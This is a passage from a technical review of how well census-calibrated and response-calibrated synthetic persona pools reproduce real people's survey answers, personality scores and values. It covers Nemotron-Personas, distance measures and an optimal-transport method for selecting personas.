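Two of the six questions, on homosexuality and on whether men make better political leaders, help determine one of the value scores in the profiles, so the profiles partly contain the answers. The other four have an average correlation of about 0.25, or roughly 6% of the variance. But the profiles left out education and occupation, which a census pool includes, and Ziaei dropped groups of fewer than five people. The true figure for a census-style profile could therefore be a little higher or lower.

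| What people answered | What the predictor used | Variance explained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How polite is this email? (US) | Demographics | 1.4% | Hu and Collier |
| Six value questions, within each of 12 countries | Demographics, religion, trust, two value scores | About 10% | Ziaei |
| How toxic is this comment? (US) | Demographics, attitudes, media habits | 10.6% | Hu and Collier |
| Should same-sex couples be allowed to marry? (US, 2012) | Variables from the same survey | 33% | Hu and Collier |
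| Presidential vote (US, 2012) | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 72% | Hu and Collier |

### Demographics against values

If demographics predict so little, something else about people must predict more, unless their answers are mostly noise. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a language model to predict a person's answers from a description of that person, then measuring how much the description reduced its error on people it hadn't seen in training. The six datasets covered American and British political opinions, hate speech, toxicity, moral judgments and preferences between chatbot responses.

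One description listed the person's demographics. Another was a *value profile*, a short text about the person's values that a second model wrote after reading some of their earlier answers. Five of the datasets recorded demographics. On four of them, the demographic description gave a small improvement that was generally not statistically significant, and the value profiles did better. The exception was a set of American opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. The value profiles also kept more than 70% of the usable information in the answers they summarised, at least on the four larger datasets.

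The comparison gives value profiles an advantage, because they are written from a person's earlier answers, which help predict later ones. But this advantage doesn't explain why demographic descriptions improved predictions so little, even with a model trained specifically to use them. The dataset closest to alignment data, in which about 1,400 people chose between chatbot responses, recorded 20 demographic variables, but it had only 8,000 ratings and the results were too noisy to support firm conclusions.

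Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few clusters by value profile. On the Pew questions, one cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives. On the toxicity data, two clusters captured 60% of the usable information, and they differed in how easily people took offence. When the researchers used four clusters, all four had nearly the same demographic makeup. A census-calibrated pool meant to produce varied toxicity labels would therefore be balanced on attributes that hardly affect the labels.

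### Differences between countries

National pools assume that countries differ, and on some questions they differ widely. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports World Values Survey figures for several of these questions. About 60% of Americans trust their family completely, compared with over 95% of Iraqis. Given a choice between freedom and security, 70% of Americans choose freedom, while 90% of Jordanians choose security.

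The study picked these contrasts because they are sharp, but most of the variance is still within countries. In a sample with equal numbers of Americans and Jordanians, nationality would explain about 38% of the variance in the choice between freedom and security. In a sample with equal numbers of Americans and Iraqis, it would explain about 18% of the variance in whether people trust their family completely.

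In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked at disagreement within countries in the same survey. For nearly half of the questions they examined in the US, answers were at least as scattered as if people had split evenly among almost three options. They also found that religion, income or occupation predicted some values much better than country did. This is encouraging for census pools because official statistics cover income and occupation.

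A model that misjudges a whole country makes the same mistake in every demographic cell, so the errors don't cancel. In the simulation study, one model estimated that about 40% of Americans and about 40% of Iraqis trust their family completely. An Iraqi pool with perfectly matched demographics would then be about 55 points too low. Models often estimate a country's average better than this, but that may be a modest achievement. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that models given demographic backstories recovered European countries' averages, though less well than averaging the neighbouring countries' survey results, and recovered almost nothing about individuals.

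### When the inference goes through

Demographic calibration can still be necessary for getting a national total right, even when demographics are nearly useless for guessing what one person thinks. In the pension example, age explains only 3.4% of the variance in support, but a 20-point gap between age groups is politically important.

If the pool has the right joint shares for the attributes that matter to a value, and personas in each cell answer with the same distribution as real people in that cell, the pool's distribution of that value will also be right, both for the whole country and for every group made up of those cells. Calibration matters more when groups differ more, because a wrong mix then causes a larger error. If every group had the same average, the composition error would be zero regardless of the shares, and an uncalibrated pool would do as well.

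When pollsters weight a survey, they assume that matching the population's demographics will also bring the answers closer to the population's, and the limits of this assumption are familiar. Song and Hong cite a 2014 simulation of Korean election polls by Jang and colleagues, in which weighting helped only to the extent that the weighting variables explained respondents' answers. Weighting by region, sex and age alone barely reduced the systematic bias.

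Reweighting the Korean persona pool to match the April 2026 register exactly on sex, age and province would improve its accuracy only slightly. The weights needed have a coefficient of variation of about 4.6%, going by the figures Song and Hong report. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error from the pool's demographic mix is therefore at most 0.046 times the standard deviation of the groups' true average answers. For an evenly split yes-or-no question where the three attributes together explain 10% of the variance, that limit is 0.7 percentage points. If the language model makes every group 5 points too liberal, the resulting error is about seven times as large as the most that better weights could remove.

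Groups tend to differ strongly when they are defined by attributes that a census doesn't record. In the simulated American survey described above, GPT-4.1-mini answered ten questions as invented respondents. The distance between its answers and real ones (0 would be a perfect match) was 0.265 with no profile and 0.090 with a full one. Removing ideology and party from the full profile raised it to 0.186, so those two attributes account for more than half of the improvement. NVIDIA's US pool has neither. Batzner and colleagues found political views among the personas' attributes in only 16 of the 63 persona studies they reviewed.

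*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* found the same divide with different data. Attitudes tied to party were easy to predict, but predicting attitudes weakly tied to party required information about the individual that 28 other survey answers didn't provide. The pattern held for three families of language model and for the random forest, so it is more likely a fact about people than a weakness of the models.

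A developer could instead keep only the cases where people with the same demographics give the same answer. Zhu and colleagues did this with profiles built from 11 attributes, including country, income, occupation and religion, and discarded any profile whose members disagreed on a question. The model they trained on the rest chose the exact answer 48.6% of the time for profiles it hadn't seen, about the same as GPT-4o without that training (48.5%).

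The filter is weaker than it sounds, though. Only about a third of the samples shared a profile with anyone else, and the filter can't detect disagreement in a profile with one member. Most of the apparent consensus in the training data may be one person's answers, which would help explain why a model trained on it still missed more than half of the answers.

Hu and Collier suggest a check that a developer can run before generating anything, which is to regress survey answers to the question of interest on the attributes the personas will have. When they prompted models with personas, the best models recovered up to 81% of the variation the regression could explain, but almost none where the regression explained less than 10%. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may use weak signals better. The check needs answers from real people, and a developer who has those can also calculate t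 for the larger cells and compare it with the personas' replies.

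## What values census-based personas express when questioned

Researchers measure answer error, the part of a pool's error that remains even when its demographic shares are correct, by giving personas a questionnaire that real people have already filled in and comparing the answers. In most of these experiments, a model answers more like a population when it plays personas than when it doesn't. There is much less evidence that a persona of a given age, job and region answers like the people it represents.

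### The procedure and the distances

A program sends a language model the persona's text, an instruction to answer as that person, and a question with its options. A typical personality question asks the persona to rate a statement about being talkative from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Each persona answers every question, so a 50-item questionnaire and 5,000 personas yield 250,000 answers. The researchers then combine the items into trait scores, as they would for people.

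To get a persona's answer from a model, the program can record one sampled answer, look up the probability the model assigns to each option, or ask the model to state what percentage of people like the persona would choose each one. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares stated percentages with looked-up probabilities on opinion questions, because the two can differ even on a group's most common answer.

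Total variation distance works badly for scores on a scale because it treats a 4 in place of a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 in place of a 5. The *Wasserstein distance* takes account of how far off each answer is. With equal numbers of people and personas, it is the average gap between the two groups' scores when each group is sorted from lowest to highest. For example, if five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a trait and five personas score 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the gaps are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the distance is 0.8, even though both groups average 3.

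Hu and colleagues gave the Big Five questionnaire to six public persona sets. They use this distance and four other measures, and 0 is a perfect match on all five.

| Measure | What the researchers calculate |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | The average gap described above, one trait at a time |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | The same gap after mixing the traits in random proportions, which also picks up wrong combinations of traits |
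| Fréchet distance | For one trait, the squared gap between the averages plus the squared gap between the standard deviations (0.61 in the example); with several traits, their correlations count too |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | How much more alike two answer sheets from the same group are than two sheets from different groups |
| Correlation error | The average gap between people's and personas' correlations, over all pairs of traits |

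### Six public pools against a million people

Hu and colleagues drew 5,000 personas at random from each set and had three open models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3-70B and Phi-4) fill in the questionnaire as each persona. They compared the answers with 1,015,341 human responses. The "Big Five" column below averages the first four measures over the three models. The "Other questionnaires" column does the same for tests of grit, of concern for future consequences, and of traits that psychologists associate with firstborn children. Lower is better throughout.

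| Personas | Big Five | Other questionnaires | Correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 to 1.15 | – | – |
| Short chat profiles written by hand | 0.3825 | 0.3369 | 0.4355 |
| Google's synthetic chat profiles | 0.3837 | 0.3534 | 0.4423 |
| AlignX | 0.4013 | 0.4796 | 0.6118 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.4171 | 0.4409 | 0.8726 |
| Persona Hub | 0.4529 | 0.3478 | 0.6873 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.4738 | 0.3488 | 0.6120 |
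| Personas GPT-4o made up | 0.4199 | 0.4407 | 1.0735 |

Every set of personas does much better than no personas, but that is a weak baseline. A model without a persona answers the same questions thousands of times as a single respondent. When Hu and colleagues switched off random sampling, all the answers fell on a single point, which produced the 1.15. Any set of varied descriptions would spread the answers out.

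Nemotron-Personas comes fourth of the six public sets on the Big Five and fifth on the other questionnaires. Personas that GPT-4o made up without any census table scored almost exactly the same on both, so NVIDIA's use of census data brought no visible gain on this test. It might help on a test where answers depend more on age or occupation, since personality varies only modestly with either.

The Fréchet distance weighs heavily in the averages because it is squared and tends to be the largest of the four distances. It makes up 43% of Nemotron's total. Rankings also change with the model that answers. By Wasserstein distance alone, Nemotron is the best of the six public sets when Qwen answers (0.26) and the worst when Llama does (0.36). A developer who picked a pool based on one model's answers could easily pick the wrong one for another model.

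#### Correlations between traits

Nemotron's worst result is its correlation error of 0.8726, the highest of the six public sets. This is a large error, since correlations run from −1 to 1. On the future-consequences questionnaire its error is 1.19, and an error above 1 is possible only when the two correlations have opposite signs. So for at least some pairs, the correlation is positive in people and negative in the personas, or vice versa.

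Nemotron's error on the Big Five is 0.80, which is odd given how NVIDIA builds its personas. If the software draws the five scores separately, as the current pipeline appears to, the traits should be almost uncorrelated, and the error should equal the size of the correlations in people, which are modest. An error of 0.80 means that the traits are very strongly correlated in the personas' answers. Those correlations must have come from a language model, either when one wrote the texts or when another answered in character. One possible cause is a tendency to make some personas admirable in every respect. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, cites evidence that models give more socially desirable Big Five answers when they can infer that they are being assessed.

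#### An American pool and a global yardstick

Hu and colleagues cite NVIDIA's June 2025 announcement, so they presumably used the first release of Nemotron-Personas. That release had only American personas and was smaller than today's US pool, and its texts came from a different language model. The models that answered the questions are also old.

The human reference comes from people in 223 countries and regions who chose to take an online test in English, a limitation that Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Even a pool that reproduced American personalities perfectly would differ from the reference wherever Americans differ from the test takers, so the figure of 0.4171 is a poor measure of how well Nemotron-Personas represents Americans. Comparing pools is fairer, since none of the public sets was designed to match the test takers either, but a pool could score best because it resembles people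 who take personality tests online.

### Values questions and simulated experiments

Hu and colleagues also gave the personas about 250 questions from the World Values Survey. The comparison group closest to the American pool's home population is "North America", which has 8,355 respondents from the US, Canada and Mexico. Based on the survey's published sample sizes, only about 2,600 of them were in the US.

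Nemotron-Personas scored 0.8687 there on the Wasserstein distance, fifth of the six public sets, though all six fell between 0.82 and 0.88. On the Fréchet distance it scored 20.26, the best of the six. Neither figure is comparable with the Big Five results, because the survey's questions have scales of different lengths. On the same Fréchet distance it came last for East Asia and for a group of three western European countries. A developer would hope for this pattern from a pool of Americans, but the 20.26 was only slightly better than the 20.36 scored by the hand-written chat profiles, which have no census data behind them.

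The answering model's training also affects the results, though only slightly in a side test on Japanese respondents. When Hu and colleagues replaced Llama-3-70B with a version that had extra training in Japanese, the error, measured by Wasserstein distance, fell about 2%, from 0.7804 to 0.7621.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas scored highest among the public persona sets in simulated social-science experiments. The benchmark contains 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments, and a model has to predict an answer from a persona and a description of the experiment. The accuracy score is 1 minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the answer scale. Nemotron-Personas scored 0.6930, so its answers were off by an average of about 31% of the scale, or nearly two points on a scale from 1 to 7.

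That lead is real but modest in absolute terms. If people's answers were spread evenly over a seven-point scale, a respondent who always chose the middle option would score 0.71. The score also favors middling answers, because they are never very far off. On a second score, which compares the whole spread of answers in each experiment, the hand-written profiles beat NVIDIA's pool. In simulated online shopping sessions, Nemotron-Personas had the lowest accuracy of the four public sets tested, at 20.5 against 22.1 for the hand-written profiles.

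Hu and colleagues then selected personas by their answers, which cut the Big Five error to 0.1862. No public pool had an error nearly that low, including those built with official statistics.

### Less accurate than the average

A developer who builds a census-calibrated pool usually cares about groups as well as totals. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models on groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, which are similar to the attributes in a census pool. It compared the models' answers with human answers from ten high-quality US and Canadian surveys on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The main result is that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

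The pension example from the previous section, where 60% of the over-60s and 40% of everyone else want a higher pension, shows how this can happen. Using the 46% average for both groups is wrong by 14 points for the older group and 6 for the rest. The calibrated pool in that example correctly showed more support among the older group, but its answers were wrong by 30 points for that group and 10 for the rest, so ignoring age would have been more accurate.

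A model can also do worse than the average even when it gets the difference between groups right. If it gave 75% and 55%, the 20-point gap would be correct, but both figures would be 15 points too high. The comparison also favors the average a little, because the average comes from the survey itself, and no developer could use it for a question that nobody has asked the public. But Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and the uneven comparison doesn't explain that.

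Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Some of these groups are also the ones that census takers miss most often. A developer could correct the undercount with weights, but that would not make these personas' answers more accurate.

Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion when it tested digital twins, AI stand-ins that answer from profiles of survey respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) compares their answers with high-quality polls and reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

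Near-unanimity is a serious fault in data about values. If 70% of people hold a view but 98% of personas do, the minority shrinks from 30% to 2%, and a model's training data from those personas will contain few examples of the minority view.

Pew has an interest in the continued use of human surveys, as does the polling company Verasight. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a digital-twin system called THESEUS and found an average error of 6.6 points on the overall result, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The overall error was smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. Newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't help. Going from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000 cut the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, as one would expect if nearly all of it came from errors in the simulated answers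 rather than sampling noise.

### Too far apart or too close together

Pew's twins exaggerated group differences. Verasight found the opposite, with the answers of every party's supporters shifted towards an even split. Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic. The models erased group differences in access to services and other parts of daily experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on specific questions.

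The evidence for exaggeration is strongest when the prompt includes the persona's politics. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), four models answered questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, compared with 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for a model.

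*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes the same fault in newer models. The researchers gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents and drew one answer per question. The table divides each result by the figure for real people, so 1 would be a perfect match. The first column of figures covers two small open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, over several surveys.

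| Relative to real people | Small open models | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.39 to 1.84 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.56 to 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Share of the variance that party explains | 2.46 to 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between answers on different topics | 1.58 to 3.23 | 4.65 |

The first two errors in the table both increase the share of variance that party explains. Suppose that party explains 10% of the variance among real people, so that 10 parts in 100 lie between parties and 90 lie within them. Variance changes with the square of the spread, so multiplying the gap between parties by 2.23 raises the first figure from 10 to about 50, and multiplying the spread within parties by 0.41 cuts the second from 90 to about 15. Party then explains 50 parts out of 65, or 77%. That is 7.7 times the real share, close to the multiple of 7.56 in the table.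 The researchers compare the simulated public to "a population of ideologues".

The most capable model did worst, but it also answered all the questions for a persona in a single call, which probably made its answers more consistent. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) also reports tightly linked opinions among personas. When 28 models answered 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a single underlying dimension accounted for substantially more of the variation in answers among personas than among people. People often combine opinions that don't obviously belong together, such as wanting strict immigration rules and generous welfare. Personas do this less often, which fits the very strong links between traits in Hu and colleagues' test of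 Nemotron-Personas.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It used Pew's panel and the International Social Survey Programme, a cross-national survey, to test how giving a model a respondent's demographic profile changes the differences between groups in a synthetic survey. Most of the differences the models produced were too small. The models shrank or reversed differences in attitudes more often than differences in circumstances. The largest errors were for religion in the Pew panel and for ethnic origin in the international survey. Larger models reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

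Part of the disagreement may come from the attributes given to the models. *When Synthetic Users Fail* and *Latent-Predisposition Personas* both included party and ideology, which are strong cues. With a weaker cue, such as age or region, a model may give its usual answer. The questions matter too, because a gap near its maximum has little room to grow. If 90% of one party and 5% of the other approve of a president, almost any error will narrow the gap. On confidence in banks, where the parties barely differ, almost any error will widen it. Neither explanation covers everything. Ratto's groups didn't include party, yet the models still exaggerated some differences. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites earlier work that calls the pattern "machine bias", a tendency to favour different groups arbitrarily from one model and topic to the next.

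The personas in NVIDIA's US pool have no field for party or ideology, so weak cues are probably a bigger problem for them than strong ones. That could change if a hobby, job or turn of phrase in the text suggests a political side. No published experiment seems to have tested this, though a test would need only a set of survey questions, the pool, and a copy of the pool with the written texts removed.

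#### Why a good distance score can hide this

A persona pool can score well on the usual distance measures and still get the differences between groups wrong. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) demonstrates this with real answers to the World Values Survey, moving every country towards the average of all countries until none of them differed. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the altered answers were only 9.3% as far from the real ones as a typical language model's answers to the same questions. On a Big Five questionnaire, the figure was 2.3%.

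By this measure, erasing every difference between countries is therefore a tiny error compared with the errors models already make. Two simulated populations could have almost the same distance score even if one preserves the differences between Japan and Brazil and the other erases them. Exaggeration is just as hard to detect, because increasing each country's deviation from the average by half added between 0.6% and 3.9% of a typical model's distance.

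The Big Five comparison of public pools has the same limitation. It measures 5,000 personas against one worldwide reference, so it doesn't test whether old personas differ from young ones as they should.

### Does more written detail help?

NVIDIA expands a few census attributes into several paragraphs about each persona. Two 2025 papers start from similar census attributes and have a language model fill in the rest, but they make opposite recommendations about how much it should write.

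In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire to personas described in increasing detail. With more detail, the personas' trait scores became more stable and easier to tell apart, although the gains eventually shrank. The researchers also plotted average trait scores by age, because those curves look similar in many countries, and found that the simulated curves moved closer to the human ones as detail increased.

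In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li and colleagues found that adding model-written detail to personas can make simulations worse. They built American personas in stages, from census attributes alone to free-form descriptions written by a model, and used them to simulate presidential elections and answer opinion questions. The simulated public moved further left as the model wrote more of each persona. The model's descriptions were also persistently upbeat, with little about hardship.

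These results are largely compatible, because the two teams measured different things. A simple calculation shows how one process could produce both. Suppose that with a bare census profile, the answering model says yes to a political question 50% of the time. Suppose also that each sentence added to the profile multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.2, because the model writing the sentences is slightly more likely to describe people who would say yes. After ten sentences the odds are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, and the persona says yes 86% of the time.

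That persona is more stable, and gives the same answer 76% of the time when asked the same question twice, up from 50%. Bai and colleagues would count this as an improvement, but Li and colleagues would see that the share of yes answers in the simulated public had moved from 50% to 86%. The balance of the added details matters more than their quantity, because if they leaned towards yes for half of the personas and towards no for the rest, stability would still rise and the average would stay at 50%.

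The main dispute is over whether a simulated population gets closer to the real one as a model writes more. Bai and colleagues say that it does, and their subtitle includes the phrase "All You Need". Their evidence is narrower than that claim. Curves of average personality by age don't measure whether people of the same age differ enough from each other, and they don't cover political opinions. The researchers deliberately avoid the standard tests of whether answers to a personality questionnaire relate to each other as expected. They argue that even human data from different countries often fail those tests, so every model would fail too and any progress would be hidden. This is a fair reason to track progress in some other way, but a measure of progress doesn't show developers whether the personas are good enough to use.

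Li and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to values because it can be compared with real election results. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may lean less. To settle the matter, researchers could give the same personas, at each level of detail, both a Big Five questionnaire and opinion questions with known human answers.

The source of a persona's details also matters. Bai and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on profiles of fictional characters from Wikidata, an open database, so that the answering model received facts it hadn't just made up. Census pools can't do this because the census contains no further facts to draw on. Since NVIDIA's personality draw appears to ignore age, any realistic age curve in its personas would have to come from the language model.

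### What the personas get right

The strongest argument for personas is that a model without them does worse. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, even the weakest public persona set roughly halved the Big Five error. *Speak vs. Know* similarly concludes from earlier research on opinion surveys that prompting a model with a group's description, or with examples of its answers, can narrow the gap between the model's answers and the real group's but can't close it.

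Synthetic respondents also reproduce some attitudes well. González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, generated 189,696 synthetic respondents to match a Chilean opinion survey, using 128 combinations of prompt, model and question. On questions about trust, the models' answers agreed with the human respondents' answers more than 90% of the time. Agreement varied widely between questions and was highest for respondents aged 45 to 59.

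The meaning of agreement above 90% depends on how divided the public is. If nine Chileans in ten distrust an institution, a program that answers "distrust" for everyone will be right 90% of the time. It would also score about 0.95 on F1, the other measure the researchers report, which combines the share of predicted answers that are correct with the share of real answers the model finds. A model that knows a country's majority opinion can therefore do very well without knowing anything about the individuals or groups in it.

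THESEUS, the system that Verasight tested, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress. That is close enough for a rough reading of the national mood, which defenders can argue is often all a user needs. But pollsters ask those two questions constantly, and a model's training data is full of their results. On newer or less prominent questions, THESEUS was off by as much as 12.8 points.

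This is awkward for developers of alignment data, who would gain most from personas on questions that no pollster has asked, such as how an assistant should respond to a user who wants help writing a cruel joke about a relative. Song and Hong describe a demographic match as necessary but not sufficient for valid answers, and developers usually have no human answers to such questions to compare with the personas' answers.

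## Matching personas to people's answers instead of their demographics

Hu and colleagues' own persona pool is the most developed example of response calibration, which uses real people's answers to a questionnaire to choose which personas to keep.

### From old posts to answer sheets

Hu and colleagues started with about 136 million posts from Reddit, Twitter and an archive of blogs. They discarded short and promotional posts and had Llama-3.3-70B clean the rest and grade them for personal content. They then grouped the remaining posts by author, dropped authors with fewer than six, and had a model describe each of the others in at most 100 words, using only what the posts supported. One description places a frugal young man in Canada because he mentions Tim Hortons. A second round of grading removed more than a quarter of the descriptions and left 160,409 personas.

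A language model then answers the 50 Big Five items as each persona. Persona i's answers are x_i, a list of 50 numbers from 1 to 5, and person j's answers are y_j. There are N personas and M people, with M about a million in this case.

The first step compares how common each persona's answers are among people and among personas. It places a narrow bell curve on every answer sheet and adds the curves up:

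human density at x = (1/M) × Σ_j bell curve centred on y_j, evaluated at x

The persona density uses the x_i in the same way. Each persona gets a weight:

w_i = human density at x_i ÷ persona density at x_i

A persona has a weight of 2 if answers like its own are twice as common among people as among personas. Hu and colleagues rank the personas by weight and keep the top 70% (112,286 personas), a method they call importance-based selection.

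The second step uses optimal transport, a method for pairing two groups at the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing a persona with a person is the squared difference between their answers, with a weight ω_k for each question k:

C_ij = Σ_k ω_k × (x_ik − y_jk)²

A transport plan Γ records how much of persona i goes to person j. Every persona must hand out the same total, every person must receive the same total, and the plan minimises

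Σ_ij Γ_ij × C_ij + ε × Σ_ij Γ_ij × (log Γ_ij − 1)

The first sum is the cost. The second, with a small ε, spreads each persona over several people, which makes the problem much faster to solve. If too many personas crowd into one region of the answer space, there aren't enough nearby people to go round, and some of the crowd must pair with people further away. A persona's average cost c_i therefore shows how badly it fits. The chance of drawing a persona falls as that cost rises:

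π_i = exp(−c_i/τ) ÷ Σ_k exp(−c_k/τ)

The setting τ controls how sharply a high cost counts against a persona. The final pool is 5,000 draws with these probabilities.

### Ten personas and one question

This example uses one question with answers from 1 to 5 and ten personas whose answers are too high overall. It sets τ = 0.5 and ε = 0. The figures below are invented, and the shares are rounded.

| Answer | People | Personas | Weight | Share after the cut | Transport cost | Share after resampling |
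|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1.00 | 14% | 0.30 | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 2.00 | 14% | 0.00 | 26% |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | 3.00 | 14% | 0.10 | 21% |
| 4 | 30% | 4 | 0.75 | 57% | 0.48 | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 3 | 0.33 | 0% | – | 0% |

The cut removes the three personas who answered 5. The four who answered 4 then make up 57% of the pool, but only 30% of people gave that answer, so many of them are paired with people who answered 3 or 5 in the transport plan. This raises their transport cost, and resampling lowers their share to 40%. The Wasserstein distance between the personas' answers and the people's (the average gap between sorted answers) drops from 0.60 to 0.33 after the cut and to 0.24 after resampling.

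The cut-off also removed every persona that answered 5, although a tenth of people gave that answer. It eliminates an overrepresented group when it should only shrink it. In this example, drawing personas in proportion to their weights would have reproduced the people's shares exactly.

That simpler method breaks down with 50 questions. The bell curves have a width of 0.2, so two answer sheets that differ by one point on one question are five widths apart, where the curve is at about four millionths of its peak. If the calculation runs on all 50 answers, as the formulas imply, almost every persona is alone in its neighbourhood, and its weight mostly depends on how close the nearest person is. This may be why changing the width from 0.1 to 0.5 barely altered the results. It would also mean that the transport step is mostly responsible for thinning out crowds.

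### What the selection gains

On the Big Five, the selected pool has an average error of 0.1862, 29% lower than the 0.2634 for a random 5,000 from the same 160,409 personas. On the three questionnaires not used in the selection, its error is 0.2260, 5% lower than the random sample's 0.2386.

The random subset is the right comparison because it separates the effect of selecting personas from the effect of their source. The best public pool scored 0.3369 on those three questionnaires, so writing personas from real people's posts accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the selected pool's advantage over it.

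Hu and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance after each step, with Qwen2.5-72B answering. The distance was 0.2221 for the random subset, 0.1834 after the first step, and 0.1619 after the second. Raking, a reweighting method pollsters use, reached 0.2063. The advantage over the random subset persisted across five repeated runs, except on one measure for the grit questionnaire. In simulated social-science experiments, the accuracy score rose from 71.6 to 72.3 out of 100, a reliable but small gain.

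Matching personas to people's answers on one questionnaire doesn't reliably improve the match on another. When Hu and colleagues selected personas on the future-consequences or grit questionnaire, the Fréchet distance on the firstborn-traits questionnaire was 0.4653 and 0.4750, no better than the 0.4624 of a random subset. Selecting on the Big Five lowered it to 0.4220, probably because that test covers more of personality and has far more respondents.

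On Nemotron-Personas, the method cut the distance on the same firstborn questionnaire from 0.961 to 0.878, still nearly twice that of unselected personas from social media. Selection can only choose among the answers that a pool's personas already give. On World Values Survey questions, the distance fell by 5% for North America and by 10% for East Asia. Selecting among American personas helped most with East Asia, probably because the target was a worldwide sample and selection pulled the pool towards a world average.

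### Whose answers, and which model gave them

The human reference data still come from people who chose to take the test online in English, so even personas that matched them perfectly wouldn't represent a country. The filter for harmful content can also reduce the number of source posts about adversity and social tension, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Li and colleagues found, among other faults, that model-written personas are too upbeat, and starting from real posts doesn't fix this if the filter removes the unhappy ones.

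The answers, meanwhile, come from a language model reading the persona, so the fit belongs to the persona and the model together. The gains differ a great deal between answering models. This table averages the four distances for each:

| Model that answers | Random subset | Selected pool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.287 | 0.172 | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.361 | 0.259 | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 10% |

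Phi-4 with unselected personas beats both other models with selected ones, so on this test changing the model affects the results more than selecting the personas does.

Answers also change with newer models. When GPT-5.5 answered as Nemotron personas, the average error was about 16% lower than with Qwen. A developer who calibrates a pool on one model and then generates data with its successor should therefore repeat the calibration. This is manageable, since 160,000 personas answering 50 questions produce eight million short answers.

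#### Personality is the target

In support of their approach, Hu and colleagues cite a mathematical bound. If some outcome f depends smoothly on people's answers, then

|average of f among people − average of f among personas| ≤ L × Wasserstein distance

where L is the most that f can change for each unit of change in the answers. Section 5's limit on composition error had the same form, and this one has a similar gap. It covers only outcomes that depend on the questionnaire answers and nothing else. Someone's view of inheritance tax isn't a function of 50 items about being talkative or tidy, so two populations could match perfectly on those items and disagree entirely about the tax.

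The method uses a language model to fill in values. To build personas for the World Values Survey, Hu and colleagues retrieve the most relevant of the selected personas and have Qwen rewrite them for a country. The German prompt specifies a person "with typical views on family life, work-life balance, and social welfare". In their example, a 25-year-old married man who is saving for a house becomes Markus from Munich, who supports welfare policies and puts collective well-being above individualism, although the original persona doesn't mention welfare. Human raters flagged only 9 of 210 such rewrites for stereotyping or unsupported additions, but response calibration should replace a model's guesses about what is typical of Germans.

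These rewritten personas had the lowest error of any pool on the survey. For North America, selection and rewriting together reduced the Wasserstein distance by about 5%, from 0.815 for the mined personas to 0.774.

#### Nothing holds the demographics in place

None of the formulas includes age, sex, region or occupation. The initial personas reflect the mix of people who post in English on Reddit, Twitter and blogs, and the selection then changes that mix without a demographic target. Personality differs somewhat between men and women and between age groups, so choosing personas by personality also changes the sex and age mix. Many descriptions give demographics only as a guess ("likely female") and some omit them, which makes the resulting mix hard to measure.

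### Other sources for what a persona thinks

The 100-word limit keeps those personas close to their sources, and raters judged 208 of 210 faithful to the posts. Longer personas are less faithful. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) used a model to write first-person life stories from the posts of 3,000 users of the social network Bluesky, who each had 100 to 1,000 posts over two years. They then split a sample of the stories into single claims and checked each one against the user's posts. The posts supported 58% of the claims in stories based on fewer than 20 posts and 75% in stories based on more than 200, so the model added a quarter of the claims in even the best-documented stories.

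Unlike Hu and colleagues, they match demographics. A model reads each story and answers demographic questions as its narrator, and a program assigns each respondent in a Pew survey to the persona with the closest profile. They then compare the matched personas' opinions with the respondents' on two waves of the survey. The baseline is Anthology, a set of life stories invented by a larger model.

| Distance from real opinions | First wave | Second wave |
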